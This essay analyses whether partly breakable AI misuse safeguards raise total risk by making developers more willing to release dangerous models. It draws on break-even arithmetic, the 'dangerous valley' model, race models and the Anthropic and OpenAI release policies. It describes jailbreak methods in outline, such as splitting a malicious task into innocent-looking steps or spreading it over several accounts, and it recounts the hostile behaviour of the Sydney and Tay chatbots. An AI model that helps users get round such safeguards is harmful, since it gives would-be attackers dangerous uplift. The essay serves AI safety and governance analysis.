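# Breakable misuse safeguards and the decision to release dangerous AI models

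## The argument and the terms it uses

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop users of an AI model from getting harmful help from it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to general-purpose models that write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long technical tasks. These abilities could also help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, so the companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, add automatic filters and watch for abuse. Researchers who test these safeguards often find ways past them.

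It is possible to argue that such breakable protection leaves the world less safe than no protection would. Suppose a company has built a model that it considers too dangerous to hand to the public as it stands. With no means of guarding the model, the company would keep it back. With a partly effective means, the company puts the model on sale, some users get past the guard, and those users now have help that would otherwise have stayed inside the company. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

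1. In general release without safeguards, the model would be dangerous.
2. Without safeguards, the developer would withhold the model.
3. Users can break the safeguards.
4. The risk that remains after a release with safeguards is greater than the risk of withholding the model.
5. So the safeguards raised total risk.

General release here means giving the public access to a model, while limited release means giving access only to a small group of vetted users. Withholding a model means not giving it a general release, so a company can withhold a model and still use it in-house or share it with vetted customers. Withholding also has risks, such as theft of the model, and premise 4 compares the guarded release with those risks, not with perfect safety.

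The argument can hold even if safeguards work fairly well. A release with safeguards may be far safer than one without them, but if premise 2 is right, the model would never have been released without them. Premise 4 can also be false even when users can break the safeguards. If breaking them takes months of expert effort and yields only what a search engine would have given, the release adds almost no risk. The conclusion is only about risk, and a release also brings benefits, for instance to people who defend computer networks, so someone could accept every premise and still think the release worthwhile.

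Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) make a closely related argument in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. They point out that work to make an AI system behave as its developer intends can make large-scale accidents or misuse more likely by making the developer more likely to deploy the system. They call the range of safety levels in which this happens the "dangerous valley". They still judge the work very beneficial overall, and they expect measures such as licensing to contain the problem.

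In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne defend a much broader version of the argument, directed at AI safety measures in general. Their model case is a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk lets her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. Applied to AI, this reasoning needs strong premises: a serious failure will come sooner or later, failures get worse as systems get more powerful, and safety measures postpone the first failure until systems are more powerful. The argument about releases doesn't need these premises, only a comparison between what a company does with a model that has safeguards and what it would have done with the same model without them.

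### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes the usual method. Developers train the model to imitate sample answers, including refusals, and reward it for producing the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare several. This changes the model's behavior but leaves its underlying abilities in place, so a model that declines to explain a procedure may still be able to explain it. Attackers therefore look for wording that avoids a refusal.

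A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. The developer decides how readily it blocks them. In 2026, Anthropic described a "safety margin" in the classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5, meaning harmless or low-risk requests that the classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin stops more attackers but also turns away more ordinary users. Developers also monitor how people use the model over time for signs of misuse, such as repeated probing on one dangerous subject, and they can ban accounts.

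A harmless request can show how these layers work. A reader commenting on Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) described asking Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. Nothing blocked the question, and the model began to answer without refusing. Then the reply broke off mid-sentence, after the phrase "biological monitoring" and the word "enhanced" had appeared in that sentence, and the chat shut down. The reader guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had set off a filter for dangerous biology. If the guess is right, refusal training let the request through and a classifier wrongly stopped the answer. If the classifier had also let it through, monitoring could still have caught a user who kept coming back, but it works largely after the fact and cannot take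 back an answer.

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks get past refusal training by making a harmful request look harmless. Others get around the filters. The Frontier Model Forum mentions users who split a malicious task into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts.

Jailbreaks vary greatly in scope. A narrow one may yield a single answer or work only in one odd setting, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so that the user can use the model as if it had no safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that researchers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reported real progress in defence but said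 that their team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. However, the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested safeguards against widely accessible jailbreaks, found that some systems resisted the families of jailbreak it tried while others had numerous weaknesses.

Developers do not dispute premise 3 as a bare statement of possibility. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that it suspects no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that it expects someone will eventually find universal ones. Read this way, the premise does not cover how much effort a jailbreak takes or how long it works before the developer closes it.

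How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on uplift, the harmful ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools would give. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbroken model that could find it then would have given large uplift, because the example assumes that no other tool could. A model that finds the same flaw today gives no uplift, since every security scanner detects it. Uplift also depends on the user, because an answer that greatly helps a novice may tell an expert nothing new. Premise 4 therefore depends on uplift, since a release adds risk only to the extent that it gives somebody an ability they would have lacked if the developer had withheld the model.

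### Two ways to claim that a model is safe

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release either because it lacks a dangerous ability or because safeguards contain an ability it has or may have. The two claims require different evidence. A jailbreak threatens only the claim about safeguards, because bypassing them does not give a model an ability it lacks.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed, in a small demonstration on models that are now old, that a model's ability to answer chemistry questions can differ from how often it complies with dangerous requests. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's ability from chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that a person building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often the models complied.

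OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45 per cent correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15 per cent. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look alike on compliance alone, but o1 had considerably more knowledge for a jailbreak to release. Bowen and colleagues stress that this was not a formal safety evaluation, and their cut-offs for "high" ability and compliance were arbitrary. They argue that a developer should test and report both ability and compliance.

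*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out an elaborate claim of containment as a structured argument, with evidence for each step. The main claim is that an AI assistant does not raise risk above some threshold through a given class of pathways. This rests on a conditional claim that the risk stays below the threshold if the safeguards stay in place and the company follows its procedures. Part of the evidence comes from a red team, a group that deliberately attacks the system with at least the resources a novice would have.

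In the example, the developer also estimates how much risk would build up if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and commits to correcting the release within a month of discovering that the risk has passed the threshold. A jailbreak refutes this kind of case only if it does enough damage before the correction. But the case compares the risk of release with a threshold that somebody has judged tolerable, whereas premise 4 compares it with the risk of withholding the model. A release could therefore stay under the threshold and still carry more risk than no release.

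For most of the history of these models, developers relied on the claim of inability. Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, recorded a change in August 2025. He wrote that companies had said, until about three months earlier, that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Now four of them said that their most powerful models might be able to give extremists, though not states, substantial help in making biological weapons, and that they had responded with safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought some of the companies' publications were better than others.

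| Developer | Models concerned (2025) | Stein-Perlman's view of the published case for safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May), Claude Opus 4.1 (August) | Reasonable plan centred on classifiers, with decent evidence that they are robust; the fuller of the two good accounts |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent (July), GPT-5 (August) | Also a reasonable plan with decent evidence |
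| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Uses classifiers, but gives almost no information about them |
| xAI | Grok 4 (released in July; xAI announced the dangerous ability in August) | Mentions "filters" without explaining them; claims dubious |

He thought even the better accounts fell short of a full and valid case for safety. He was blunter about xAI, which reported that Grok 4 refused almost all harmful requests even without filters. He noted that the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent, though he allowed that xAI might have meant its safeguards to be narrow. He also pointed out that containment depends on securing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's classifiers. The developers therefore had to claim that extremists could not get hold of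 the weights either. He found those claims even weaker, saying that Anthropic's would be adequate if true and that xAI's were very implausible.

Stein-Perlman had doubted the earlier claims of inability too, and thought the companies' own test reports did not support them. So the change in what developers said need not mark when the models became dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the same change more cautiously, saying that multiple companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than premise 1, which says that the unguarded model would be dangerous, because the developers conceded only that it might be.

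That concession made the argument pressing. A developer that maintained its model could give no serious help with a weapon was denying premise 1, so jailbreaks did not affect its case for release. They became directly relevant once the case depended on containment. Several developers had also written rules requiring stronger safeguards once a model reached a set level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold, which made the safeguards a condition of release. One could now ask whether the developer of a particular model, such as Claude Opus 4, would have withheld it from the public if the classifiers had not been ready.

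Stein-Perlman did not draw that conclusion. He considered misuse by ordinary customers a relatively small problem, partly because a model adds danger only if it enables misuse beyond what is already possible with open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), weakly guarded models and stolen models. He added that, in the worst case, companies "can just stop widely deploying models".

### The two main replies

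One objection to premise 2 is that withholding is rarely a real option, because a developer under commercial pressure would probably have released the model anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) names two of the pressures: restricting access can harm the company that does it, and companies find it hard to coordinate.

The other reply is that layered defences still reduce harm when one layer fails, because an attacker who gets past the refusals must still get past the classifiers and the monitoring. People who give this reply accept premise 3 but dispute premise 4. Anthropic makes this argument about Claude Fable 5. The company says the model's layered defences make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and reduce its risks to about the level of models already on the market.

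## When partial protection raises total risk

Safeguards make a release less dangerous but can also make it more likely, and simple arithmetic shows when the second effect outweighs the first.

### The break-even condition

Let A be the added risk, meaning the risk of a general release without safeguards minus the risk that remains if the developer withholds the model. Let e be the removed share, the fraction of A that the safeguards remove, so that a release with safeguards adds (1 − e) × A. Let p0 be the chance that the developer releases the model without safeguards, and p1 the chance that it releases the model with them. Risk can mean the chance of a catastrophe or the expected number of deaths, as long as the same measure is used throughout.

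Weighted by the chance of release, the expected added risk is:

- p0 × A without safeguards
- p1 × (1 − e) × A with safeguards

Safeguards raise expected risk if the second figure is larger than the first. A appears in both and drops out, which leaves:

p1 / p0 > 1 / (1 − e)

The left side is the factor by which safeguards multiply the chance of release, and the right side is the factor by which they divide the risk a release adds. Safeguards that remove 90% of that added risk divide it by ten, so they raise total risk only if they make release more than ten times as likely.

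Suppose that e is 0.9 and that the developer is certain to release the model once it has the safeguards, so p1 is 1. If there was only a 5 per cent chance that it would have released the model without them, expected added risk doubles from 0.05A to 0.1A. If the chance was 50 per cent, expected added risk falls to a fifth, from 0.5A to 0.1A. The safeguards are equally easy to break in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely the developer was to release without them.

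When p1 is 1, the break-even value of p0 is 1 − e. Safeguards that remove half of the added risk backfire if p0 was below 50 per cent, while safeguards that remove 99 per cent backfire only if p0 was below 1 per cent. If the developer was certain to withhold the model, p0 is zero, and any imperfect safeguard that leads to a release raises risk. If the developer was certain to release it, p0 is 1, and no safeguard can backfire in this way because p1 cannot be higher than 1. The argument therefore still works if premise 2, that the developer would withhold an unguarded model, is only likely to be true. How likely it must be depends on the quality of the safeguards.

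Improving existing safeguards can also raise total risk, because the probability of release can depend on how good the safeguards are. Suppose a nervous developer has a 30 per cent chance of releasing a model with safeguards that remove 80 per cent of the added risk, A, but is certain to release it with safeguards that remove 90 per cent. The better safeguards raise the expected added risk from 0.06A to 0.1A. Once release is certain, further improvements can only reduce the risk.

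Because A drops out, any positive value of A determines only the size of the effect, not its direction. If an unguarded release would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, the doubling in the first case above raises the expected addition from 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If the release would add 0.01 percentage points, the same doubling raises the expected addition from one in 200,000 to one in 100,000. Where rivals already sell similar models, A may be small enough that the backfire hardly matters, even though it occurs according to the break-even condition.

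Releases also differ in how many people they reach. A company might sell an unguarded model only to subscribers in one country, but offer the same model free worldwide once it has safeguards. If risk is proportional to the number of people with access, offering the model to a twentieth of the public adds as much expected risk as a one-in-twenty chance of offering it to everyone. The equivalence is rough because a determined attacker may get access even when there are few customers. Still, safeguards can raise total risk by widening access, even when the developer would have made a more limited release without them.

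### The dangerous valley

The break-even condition takes the release probabilities as given. In describing a "dangerous valley", Guest and colleagues give a reason why a self-interested developer would switch from withholding a model to releasing it before the release is good for everyone else. The developer collects much of the profit but bears only part of the damage if something goes wrong, so it accepts more risk than society should.

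Guest and colleagues describe the idea in words, but it can also be expressed as a simple model. Let x be the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe, and let H be the harm the catastrophe would cause. The developer gains b from the release, and society as a whole, including the developer, gains B. The developer bears a share s of the harm, so its expected loss is x × s × H. It releases the model if this is less than b, that is, if x < b/(sH). Society's gain exceeds its expected loss only if x < B/H. When the developer's limit is higher than society's, the valley is the range of x between them.

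These figures are invented to show how the model works. Suppose the developer gains $10 billion, society gains $30 billion, a catastrophe costs $1,000 billion and the developer bears 5 per cent of that cost. The developer releases the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent, but society gains from the release only if the chance is below 3 per cent. In the valley, from 3 to 20 per cent, the developer releases the model even though society does not gain from it.

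| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Developer's choice | Society's net result from a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $20 billion | Withhold | −$370 billion |
| 15% | $7.5 billion | Release | −$120 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | Release | −$70 billion |
| 2% | $1 billion | Release | +$10 billion |

A safeguard that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 10 per cent removes three quarters of the danger of releasing a model. But it also leads the developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, at a net expected cost to society of $70 billion. A safeguard that cuts the chance from 15 to 10 per cent is worth $50 billion to society, because the developer would have released the model either way. In this model, safeguards do harm only when they lower the risk enough for the developer to release, but not enough for the release to benefit society.

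In the last row, the safeguard cuts the chance from 40 to 2 per cent, so the developer releases a model it would otherwise have withheld, and the risk to society rises from zero to 2 per cent. The argument's conclusion that the safeguard raises total risk is therefore true. But the release brings $30 billion in benefits against an expected loss of $20 billion, so society is better off. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or who objects to setting profits against deaths, would put society's limit below 3 per cent.

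Whether there is a valley does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be, because the developer's limit is above society's only if s < b/B, a condition that does not include H. With the invented figures, b/B is one third, so a developer that bore more than a third of the damage would no longer be too eager to release. A costlier catastrophe would shift the valley but not eliminate it. If H were $10,000 billion, the valley would run from 0.3 to 2 per cent.

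Guest and colleagues look for ways to bring the developer's interests closer to society's. One is a "windfall clause", under which developers would share out profits above some very high level. If such a clause took $6 billion of the developer's $10 billion, the upper edge would fall from 20 to 8 per cent, and the developer would withhold the model at 10 per cent. Another is licensing, which would let a regulator refuse a release that the developer wants. But regulators can make the same mistake. Guest and colleagues point out that the valley applies to anyone with influence over the decision, including the public, because a somewhat safer system may win over people who would have opposed a release. They add that a similar valley can appear earlier, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model that could be dangerous even before release.

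As an argument about actual companies, the valley is weakest at its upper edge, which assumes that the developer bears enough of the damage to hold back when the danger is high. Suppose the developer bears 2 per cent of the damage instead of 5, perhaps because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm. The upper edge then moves to 50 per cent, and the developer releases the model even at 40 per cent. The safeguard that cost society $70 billion now makes society $300 billion better off. Safeguards are therefore worth more when the developer bears less of the damage.

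Developers also have one less reason to withhold a model that can be misused than one that fails in other ways. Guest and colleagues note that a developer may hold back a system that does not behave as intended partly because it would be of little use to anyone. That reason doesn't carry over well to misuse, because a model that helps everyone who asks, including attackers, can still be an excellent product for honest customers.

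### Misjudged safeguards and lost warnings

In the valley described above, the developer knows how large the risk is. Guest and colleagues note that a developer may also enter the valley without realising it, because it misjudges the danger or the strength of its safeguards. Suppose, using the same invented figures, that the developer believes the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent when it is really 30 per cent. It releases the model expecting a net gain of $5 billion, but at the true risk its expected loss is $5 billion and society's is $270 billion.

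A developer can make this mistake without being selfish. One that cared about everyone equally would release the model at any chance below 3 per cent. If it believed the chance was 2 per cent when it was actually 10 per cent, it would cause the same $70 billion loss as the selfish developer. Making companies pay for the harm they do would therefore not be enough to prevent this mistake.

The developer applies the break-even condition using its own estimate of the share of added risk that its safeguards remove, but the risk to the public depends on the actual share. Suppose p0 is 10 per cent and the developer releases the model because it thinks its safeguards remove 99 per cent of the added risk. If it is right, expected added risk falls from 0.1A to 0.01A. If the safeguards remove only 80 per cent, expected added risk doubles to 0.2A.

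A developer may overrate its safeguards because it did not foresee a jailbreak. Guest and colleagues give as a possible example Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which online trolls got to post so many abusive messages that Microsoft took it down. A developer may also guard against one danger but overlook related ones. Guest and colleagues imagine a model that has been trained not to advise on using viruses as weapons but would still advise on other pathogens. They also warn of "safety-washing", where a developer does work that looks like safety in order to protect its reputation or avoid regulation. Regulators and the public may then overrate the safeguards even if the developer's own engineers do not.

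A developer can also underrate its safeguards and withhold a model that would have been safe enough, so misjudgement raises risk on average only if developers tend towards optimism. There is some reason to expect that they do, since they profit from a release, and Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors partly because auditors have less to gain from a favourable finding. They also want developers to keep the ability to change or withdraw a release, which limits the harm from a mistake noticed in time but helps little if the mistake comes to light only after an attack.

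Safeguards may also work well enough to hide a problem. Guest and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which became notorious in 2023 for hostile and erratic replies. Microsoft could apparently have used existing training methods to make it behave better, but Guest and colleagues suggest that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. The methods might not have worked on more capable systems, so a well-behaved Bing could have given people false confidence about later ones. The episode instead made more people aware of the problem and did little harm.

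The break-even condition concerns a single model, but in the lost-warning variant, safeguards reduce the harm from today's model and raise the risk from later ones, because society sees fewer small failures and prepares less for large ones. Safeguards do net harm if the reduction in the chance of a useful response, multiplied by the value of that response, is greater than the harm prevented. If a minor incident would cost $1 billion and would raise the chance of rules worth $100 billion by two percentage points, then preventing it costs $1 billion on balance. These figures are also invented, and nobody has a good estimate of how much an incident would change the chance of such rules.

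The Bing case is weak evidence. Guest and colleagues point to greater awareness, which doesn't show that anyone took precautions they would otherwise have skipped. The warning also did little harm, since rude messages from a chatbot hurt few people, but a warning in the form of a biological attack could do far more. Researchers can provide a warning without the harm by breaking a model's safeguards and publishing the result, which shows that the protection is weak while it still stops most other people. The variant is strongest where developers patch each jailbreak quietly and outsiders hear only that the model is safe.

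### Earlier releases and races

Safeguards can also affect when a model is released. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who heads the company Encultured AI, made a similar point about reliability research. In his post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he scored research fields by how much they help humanity survive the development of AI. He gave 1 out of 10 to out-of-distribution robustness, which means getting AI systems to work dependably on inputs unlike their training data, and called all his scores entirely subjective. In the discussion of the post, he explained that progress in the field "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time".

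The remark depends on the assumption that companies release a technology once its reliability reaches a certain level. Another participant spelled this out, and Critch more or less accepted it. Better research then gets companies to that level sooner, but the product is no more reliable at release. The equivalent for misuse safeguards would be a developer that releases a model as soon as the remaining risk, (1 − e) × A, falls to a level it can tolerate. Stronger safeguards would then bring the release forward without lowering its risk, and the public would live with the tolerated risk for a few more months.

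The participant who spelled out the assumption also disputed it, suggesting that companies weigh several qualities against each other. A company might release a product when its reliability and speed add up to some total. If reliability improved, the company would then release a product that is more reliable and somewhat slower, keeping part of the safety gain. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in practice that treating it as the only factor seems roughly right, but neither of them offered data.

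Critch's remark applies less directly to misuse safeguards than to work on reliability. Customers want reliability and will wait for it, whereas safeguards against misuse mostly get in their way. If these safeguards bring a release forward, it is because the company's own rules require them or because the company fears a scandal or legal trouble. Critch also did not treat his remark as a reason to stop the research. He said that the research contributed little directly to humanity's long-term prospects, but that he was not advocating fear of it.

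Critch's assumption leaves out rivals. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, model two states racing to use a dangerous new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. A state with enough knowledge can also use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the danger of a disaster, which would hurt both states. Waiting can help because both states may learn more over time, and a state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology safely. The model sets the harm to each state at 1 for a disaster, 0 for winning, and somewhere between 0 and 1 for losing. Stafford and colleagues call the harm from losing "enmity", since it reflects how much each state dreads the other's victory.

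They then ask what happens when the powerful version becomes safer. One of their worked examples has an enmity of 0.3 and a race in which one state is ahead. The weaker version carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster each time a state uses it. The states' behaviour depends on the danger of the most powerful version available to each:

- If the chance of disaster is above about 20 per cent, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up they use only the weaker version.
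- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both turn to the powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage.

Making the technology a little safer can therefore make the whole race more dangerous. Cutting the danger of each use from 21 to 16 per cent removes about a quarter of it, but also makes two cautious states reckless. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. A cut from 16 to 10 per cent doesn't have this effect, because the states were already using the powerful version and could hardly become bolder.

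Stafford and colleagues prove a form of the result for two evenly matched states, provided the weaker version of the technology carries little risk and works neither too badly nor too well. Overall risk rises as the powerful version becomes more dangerous, then drops when both states give it up for the weaker one. For races with a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of values. The pattern also holds when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, or when there are more than two racers. Throughout, they consider the least risky behaviour that is stable for both sides, so an actual race could go worse.

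In the model, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. But higher enmity makes safety improvements more likely to help, because states that dread losing would use the dangerous version anyway. A higher p0 has the same effect in the break-even condition. Fierce competition is therefore bad for safety, but it also weakens the argument that safeguards raise total risk.

The model only partly fits companies. Its race ends with a single winner, while a company that releases a chatbot first can lose its lead within months. This difference matters because Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found, using a later model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a larger chance of victory. The danger in the 2022 model also comes from the state that uses the technology, not from customers who misuse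 it. Finally, a disaster in the model is irreversible, whereas a company can withdraw a product.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version of a technology safe so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful. For AI models, the second suggestion would mean working on safeguards for a weaker model that customers will accept in place of the dangerous one. The developer would then have a product to sell and less reason to release the dangerous one.

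### If failure is certain

Cappelen and colleagues go further than any of these writers in an argument that appeared in its current form in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025. Their argument about the doomed climber and her chalk requires only that, given that failure is bound to come, we should expect a delayed failure to be worse than an early one, even if not every delayed failure would be. By failure they mean something on the scale of 10,000 deaths.

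As an illustration, suppose that the damage a failure would do doubles every year, and that a system that has not yet failed has an 80 per cent chance of failing each year. If a failure in the first year does 1 unit of damage, the expected damage of the first failure is 0.8 for the first year, plus 0.32 for the second, plus 0.128 for the third, and so on, for a total of about 1.33. If a safety measure lowers the yearly chance to 60 per cent, the expected damage rises to 3, because the first failure is more likely to come in a later year, when it does more damage.

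In this example, the safety measure increases expected damage only if it keeps dangerous development going for long enough. If development stopped after two years, the measure would slightly lower the expected damage, from 1.12 to 1.08. If development stopped after three, the measure would raise the damage from about 1.25 to 1.46.

Readers raised much the same point when the abstract by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne appeared on an online forum. One objected that the main safety measure being discussed is to pause or halt development, which the climber analogy fits poorly. Another asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. That goes too far, because the premises leave open how much harm a given safety measure does, but the argument does rely mainly on the premise that failure is certain.

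Cappelen and colleagues expect resistance to that premise from optimists, who could say that safety will improve until failures stop. They answer that making failures rarer doesn't help, because a longer wait makes the next failure worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt that it can, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Each step toward near-perfect safety is also harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same average rate, an unlucky fluctuation would eventually put danger ahead, and the longer that took, the worse the result would be. These are reasons for doubt, but they fall well short of showing that a catastrophic failure is certain.

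A better objection is that the argument covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, because the first attack is now on the town, but it is obviously still the right thing to do. They agree, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will come regardless, and that an early disaster might make people careful enough to prevent a later one. They accept, though, that the overall effect of safety measures is then complicated, which is a much weaker claim than that safety measures do harm.

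They also concede that not every measure works like chalk. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she fell, so they might be a good idea even though she would fall from further up. Some misuse safeguards are more like handles. A developer that monitors use and can ban accounts makes a jailbreak harder to find, and can also cut the attacker off once one has worked. Refusal training by itself is closer to chalk, since it does nothing to limit the damage after an attacker gets past it.

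One reader called the argument excellent and admitted that it counted against their own AI safety proposals, but doubted it because people seemed to be rushing ahead without any promising safety methods at all. If that is right, developers will release dangerous models with or without breakable safeguards, so p0 in the break-even condition is already close to 1.

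## How safeguards count in the decision to release

Whether a developer releases a dangerous model depends partly on rules it has written for itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that ties release to what a model can do and how well the company can guard it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists elements that such frameworks share. One is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. In outline, the frameworks take a model through these steps:

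1. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities.
2. It decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold, or whether it can no longer rule this out.
3. If so, its rules demand safeguards.
4. Its staff gather evidence that the safeguards are adequate.
5. Named people approve the release or ask for more work.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get out of the model after breaking the safeguards. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

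Because of that baseline, a model can pass the High threshold by helping far more than the tools of 2021 did, yet add little to what rival models offer in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. Crossing a threshold therefore triggers the demand for safeguards but doesn't show that the added risk, A, is large.

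OpenAI has also changed how it gathers evidence that its safeguards are adequate. It used to rerun the dangerous-ability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. In such tests, a model that refuses a task can appear unable to do it. Since 2025, staff have instead written a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and assesses how well they work and how much risk remains.

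### Claude Opus 4

The first clear case of safeguards allowing a release was Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version that had taken effect eight days earlier, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures would keep the risks below acceptable levels. It grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Earlier Claude models had needed only ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

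Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having concluded that the model could do this. It said that it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for every earlier model, and that it was still studying the question. Part of the evidence was a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial left uncertain how much the model would help someone obtain a working weapon, which takes much more than a good written plan.

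The safeguards broadly followed a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page about the policy. The plan had four layers:

- Access controls, including extra vetting of partners whose work requires looser filters.
- Classifiers that check requests and score each answer while the model is still writing it.
- Slower monitoring, in which a cheap model could skim conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
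- A procedure for finding new jailbreaks and retraining the classifiers against them.

Anthropic relied mainly on the classifiers at launch, and they covered only a narrow set of subjects connected with these weapons. It also tightened its security to make the model's weights harder to steal.

Attackers invited by Anthropic had already spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype classifier of this type without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic put a more usable version online as a public challenge in February 2025, a participant found a universal jailbreak within days. Anthropic therefore knew before it released Claude Opus 4 that a skilled person could beat this kind of protection.

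Anthropic's policy required intensive red-teaming of safeguards for general release, but it did not require them to be unbreakable. The aim was to stop attackers from getting dangerous help consistently. Anthropic gave no figure for the risk it was accepting, but the policy's changelog gives some idea of its reasoning. The company was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. On this view, an occasional leak, or a jailbreak that it could fix quickly, was tolerable.

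On the same reasoning, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, because the company thought the models in question did not warrant that protection. The timing looks convenient. The reasoning still holds if the danger grows with the number of users, but not if one capable group could do catastrophic damage with one stolen copy.

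Read literally, the 2025 policy sets p0 at zero for any model over the threshold, so any imperfect safeguard that led to a release would raise risk. But Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold. If the classifiers had not been ready, the company might have delayed the launch, or run more tests and decided the model needed only ASL-2. Having them ready probably made it easier for Anthropic to concede that the model might be dangerous, because doing so no longer meant a long delay.

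### What counts as adequate now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the company promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

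The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its weights. A developer that met this standard would come close to refuting premise 4, because the standard concerns how much danger the release adds, regardless of what an unguarded release would have done. Anthropic expects to meet the standard but does not guarantee that it will.

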